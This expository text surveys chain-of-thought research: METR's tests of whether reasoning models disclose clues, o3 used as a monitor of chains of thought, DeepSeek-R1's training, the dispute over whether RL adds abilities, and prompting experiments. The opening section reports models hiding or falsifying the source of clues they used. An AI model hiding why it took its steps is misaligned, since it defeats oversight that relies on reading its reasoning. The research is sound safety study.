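Most hints in the disclosure tests, such as "the answer is A", are simple enough for a model to use in a single pass without writing about them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's failure to mention such hints tells us little about harder reasoning, which the model can do only by writing it out.

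The team replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only problems the model had failed all ten times it tried, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email gives a brainteaser about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says to add 4 to the solution. The model has to add 3 and 8 to get 11, then add 4 to get 15. For each clue, the team estimated the probability the model assigned to the right value without writing any steps, and treated the clue as requiring steps if this was 1% or less.

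One study examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues that required steps. The chain plausibly failed both to show the steps and to mention the clue in only three runs.

This is a looser standard than the one in the earlier hint tests. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the looser standard because the calculation is there, although the model gives a false source for it. When faithfulness required acknowledging the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The result is good evidence that necessary steps appear in the text, but much weaker evidence that a model will explain why it took them.

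The written steps may be enough for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the math problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. Detection stayed at about 99% even for clues that could be used without written steps. False alarms could still be a burden. If 100 of every 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the others.

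Two things limit how far this result extends. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the team used an unusual prompt to make models rely on them. The team acknowledges that this prompt may also have made models mention the clues more often. Whether a clue requires written steps also depends on the model. DeepSeek V3 can already solve many chains of equations when it writes only dots before the answer, so a later model might work out some of these clues without writing any steps.

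### Rewritten questions and separate scores

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model can ignore its steps because the question is still in the prompt. In System 2 Attention, a first call rewrites the question, and a second call answers it after receiving only the rewrite and a fixed instruction. The original can therefore affect the answer only through the rewrite. A person can compare the two versions, put a deleted sentence back and run the second call again to see whether the answer changes.

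The comparison shows what the first call deleted, but not why. Suppose a user guesses that an actor was born in Chicago and quotes a biography that mentions Boston. If the guess leads the model to drop the line about Boston as irrelevant, the rewrite contains neither the guess nor any sign of its influence. The answering call can then reason correctly from what remains. Its chain of thought can also be unfaithful, like any other.

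When Branch-Solve-Merge is used for judging, an ordinary program adds up the judge's scores, so the last step can be fully inspected. In the invented scores for the Hawaii question, response B won 13 to 11. If a person lowers B's score on the first criterion from 5 to 3, the verdict becomes a tie. When a model does the merging, as in the story task, the final output is not guaranteed to depend on the earlier steps in this way.

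The scores themselves are harder to explain. Even with Branch-Solve-Merge, LLaMA-2 changed some of its verdicts when the responses swapped places. In those cases the order affected at least one score, but an explanation that calls a response clear or relevant wouldn't reveal this. Comparing the scores for each criterion in both orders would at least show which scores the order affected.

A related method gives some evidence that separate calls make the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested factored decomposition, in which a model answers subquestions in separate contexts before giving a final answer. On every task, inserted mistakes changed the final answer more often with this procedure than with the other methods tested, including an ordinary chain of thought. However, a model can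 rely on a sub-answer without disclosing what influenced it.

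## Models trained to reason without being asked

In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, models mostly wrote out their steps in response to instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to do this without being asked. They were trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in math and coding. DeepSeek described its training procedure in detail, so R1 is the better example to examine step by step.

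### One training step

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far only learned to predict text. They put each question into a template that asks for the reasoning first and the answer second, with tags around each. They called the resulting model R1-Zero. One step of its training went like this:

1. The model writes 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, 512 in all.
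2. A program gives each output one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags properly. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
3. The program compares each output's reward with the rewards of the other 15 outputs for the same question.
4. An update to the parameters makes the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The third step produces a number called the advantage:

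A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here r_i is the reward for output i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags properly, so that only the answers differ. If four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one output is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, no output is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that question.

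Every part of an output gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a correct solution. To keep the updates small, the team capped the effect of each one and penalized the model for differing too much from a reference copy, which they replaced every 400 training steps.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and a majority vote brought it to 86.7%. The 15.6% already included reasoning, because the template asked for it from the beginning. Training changed how well the model used its chain of thought. It also made the outputs steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum output to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the improvement probably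 comes from extra inference compute.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran more rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. An early version with these examples scored 59.0% on AIME, but the finished model reached 79.8%. The added stages helped much more with following instructions, raising the score on one benchmark from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1. R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%).

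### Does the training add abilities?

DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning taught the model new ways to solve problems or made it more often produce the kind of solution it could already write.

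Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 3.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, single-attempt accuracy rises to 45%. But pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

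Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, coding and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on a stronger model's long solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, but that the reinforcement learning they tested could not.

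One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. With hundreds of attempts, a model may hit the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if the steps were correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts. They also proved that rewarding answers alone makes correct chains more likely. If a correct chain leads to the right answer with probability α and a faulty one with probability β, the average advantage of a correct chain is

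(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

where p_c is the current share of correct chains and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β.

The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because correct chains would also become more common if training only favored chains the base model could already write. The measurements are better evidence, but they rely on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the steps, with some checks by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of its solutions was sound. The same was true for five of the only six clear cases on AIME.

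Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 tends to fall but explain it differently. In a typical setup, a model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of solving that problem in a single attempt is probably around 1/8, which already makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

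After training, models solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but they failed a larger number that the base model had solved. A model may still be able to solve a problem it fails 256 times, since a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. A stronger test was to train only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks. DeepSeek's formula gives no signal on such problems, so Chen and colleagues instead penalized every wrong answer, which pushed the model away from what it had tried. Their final method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model.

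Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains with a little help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they showed the model the teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' result on distillation.

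Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also looked for changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked its features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to something recognizable. The features that training strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks and the marks around a formula. Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. That score required both a correct answer and the correct format, and most of the rise came from better formatting. After 2,000 further training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the answers themselves.

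Other results are mixed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports single-answer accuracy on a par with reinforcement learning from changing only how a model samples, without further training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found no change in how a 1-billion-parameter model internally represents arithmetic errors, but its pass@256 on GSM8K rose slightly during training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that appeared only during training.

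Artificial tasks make it easier to know what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve problems by working forward, by working backward, or by either method. After reinforcement learning, the models taught only one method leveled off at about 60% and 50% on longer problems. The model taught both did better because it learned which method suited which problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that a model trained on number puzzles could combine operations in arrangements it had never practiced. But *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes strategies that worked on the training task and failed on unfamiliar, harder ones.

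The evidence suggests that short training runs mostly make existing solutions more reliable and easier to score. Greater reliability is useful because someone who asks once is unlikely to get a right answer that appears only once in 256 attempts. Longer runs, or runs aimed at unsolved problems, seem to add some new abilities, but the gains without a teacher are small. The main experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the largest companies achieve with far more computation.

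*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training often raised accuracy without making the reasoning more faithful, meaning that the answer depended no more on the written steps than before. The exceptions were tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, presumably because the model couldn't do them without the steps.

### Adding "think step by step" anyway

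A prompt that asks for steps may add little if the model already reasons before it answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times with "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation. Repeating the questions let them measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

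| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change in questions answered correctly all 25 times (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | no | +13.5 | fell |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | no | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | +4.4 (not significant) | fell |
| GPT-4o | no | – | no significant change |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | no | – | −17.2 |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1 | no significant change |
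| o3-mini | yes | +2.9 | no significant change |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

A dash means the report gives no figure for that model. Asking for steps made the non-reasoning models take 35% to 600% longer to answer (5 to 15 seconds more). It made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 seconds more) and improved their results by about three points at most.

The last column shows that a model's average score can rise while its consistency falls. A model that answers a question correctly 96% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. If a chain of thought causes occasional errors on easy questions, perfect scores quickly become rare, even if the model improves enough on hard questions to raise the average. This matters to anyone who runs the same task thousands of times and needs the same answer each time.

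The baseline, which told models not to explain their answers, also makes the step-by-step prompt look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use. Meincke and colleagues tested a third condition with no instructions about reasoning or format, and many models wrote a short chain of thought anyway. For these models, some of the gain in the table therefore reflects the harm done by telling them not to explain. The reasoning models could still reason internally under the direct instruction, which is probably why their results differed so little between the two prompts.

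### Exemplars, and how the answer is read

The original method of showing a model worked solutions has held up less well than the single sentence. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral was built for mathematical reasoning, Qwen 2.5 is a general model with strong math scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The table gives the best result for each kind of exemplar across prompts with 1 to 16 exemplars.

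| Prompt | Mathstral 7B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Exemplars written by the model with that sentence | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

With exemplars, Mathstral scores almost ten points lower than with the question alone, while Qwen scores only one point lower. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with exemplars as 83.4%, which would make the drop five points, but its table includes the 87.6%. The evidence that standard exemplars hurt models specialized for reasoning therefore comes mainly from Mathstral.

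The last row, where the model wrote the exemplars itself, helps to explain the loss. These exemplars did little harm to Mathstral and gave the other two models their best scores. The problem therefore seems to be the style of the GSM8K solutions, which a model has to imitate while it solves a new problem. Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction.

Llama still needed the guidance. In one problem, someone pours 10 liters of orange drink, two-thirds of it water, into 15 liters of pineapple drink, three-fifths of it water, but spills a liter of the orange drink on the way. Given only the question, Llama first answered 16 liters of water. It then worked out the right figure, 6 + 9 = 15, but kept calculating and returned to 16. As in the 2022 ablation that put the steps after the answer, reasoning after answering did not help.

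The same experiments show how easily a scoring rule can produce an apparent gain. Pushkin and colleagues extracted the final answers in two ways. The first used a program that looked for the GSM8K answer format, four hash marks followed by a number. The second used a follow-up prompt asking the model to state its answer as a single number. With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second on the same solutions, because the program found no valid answer in 96.5% of them.

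With 16 exemplars, the program's score was 81.1% and the other score was 84.5%. The program's score had risen from 3% because the extra exemplars taught Qwen to use the hash marks. A line in the prompt describing the format had the same effect, raising the one-exemplar score to 83.3%. Someone who used only the program might conclude that the exemplars had taught Qwen to reason, but the other score fell over the same range.

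Reinforcement learning can also raise scores in this way, because it rewards answers that a program recognizes. The wrapper in Du and colleagues' experiment is an example. Chen and colleagues found that their base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. Part of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from the model learning where to put its answer.

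### What a prompt still controls

Some models now let the user decide whether and how much they reason, through an on-off switch or a choice of effort levels. xAI's Grok-4.1 has such a switch, and Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, used it to compare the effect of the setting with the effect of the prompt. They gave the model 39 olympiad-level math problems at four temperatures, with and without the sentence "Solve this step by step", and took one response each time. With reasoning on, these were the numbers of correct answers out of 39:

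| Temperature | Question alone | With "Solve this step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer recommend the plain question at moderate temperatures. But the differences are only two or three problems, which another run could easily reverse, and the two prompts' totals over all four temperatures are 87 and 85. Turning reasoning on made a far larger difference, raising Grok's correct answers across both prompts from 23 to 172 out of 312.

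They also report that accuracy with reasoning was 6 times accuracy without it at temperature 0 and 14.3 times at temperature 1. The ratio grew because right answers without reasoning fell from seven to three out of 78, while accuracy with reasoning hardly changed. Scoring affected the results here too, as checking all the responses by hand raised overall accuracy from 22–24% to 29–32%.

DeepSeek advises R1 users to describe the problem directly, specify the answer format and leave out exemplars, which consistently made R1's results worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newer base model, gives one possible reason. Exemplars can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems, so the model's developers test it on such problems without them. On an easier set, they found that exemplars with longer solutions generally improved scores. An exemplar seems to set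 an expected length as well as a style, and a short one can make a model stop reasoning too early.

A model trained to reason still depends on the prompt for the facts, the task and what a finished answer should contain, and training doesn't let it recover a requirement that the user left out. Irrelevant text can still cause reasoning models to make mistakes, so removing it remains useful. Some of these models now learn to split their work into parallel parts without a separate prompt. On ordinary math questions, "Let's think step by step" now makes little difference, but telling a model to answer without reasoning first still has a large effect if the model has no separate reasoning mode.
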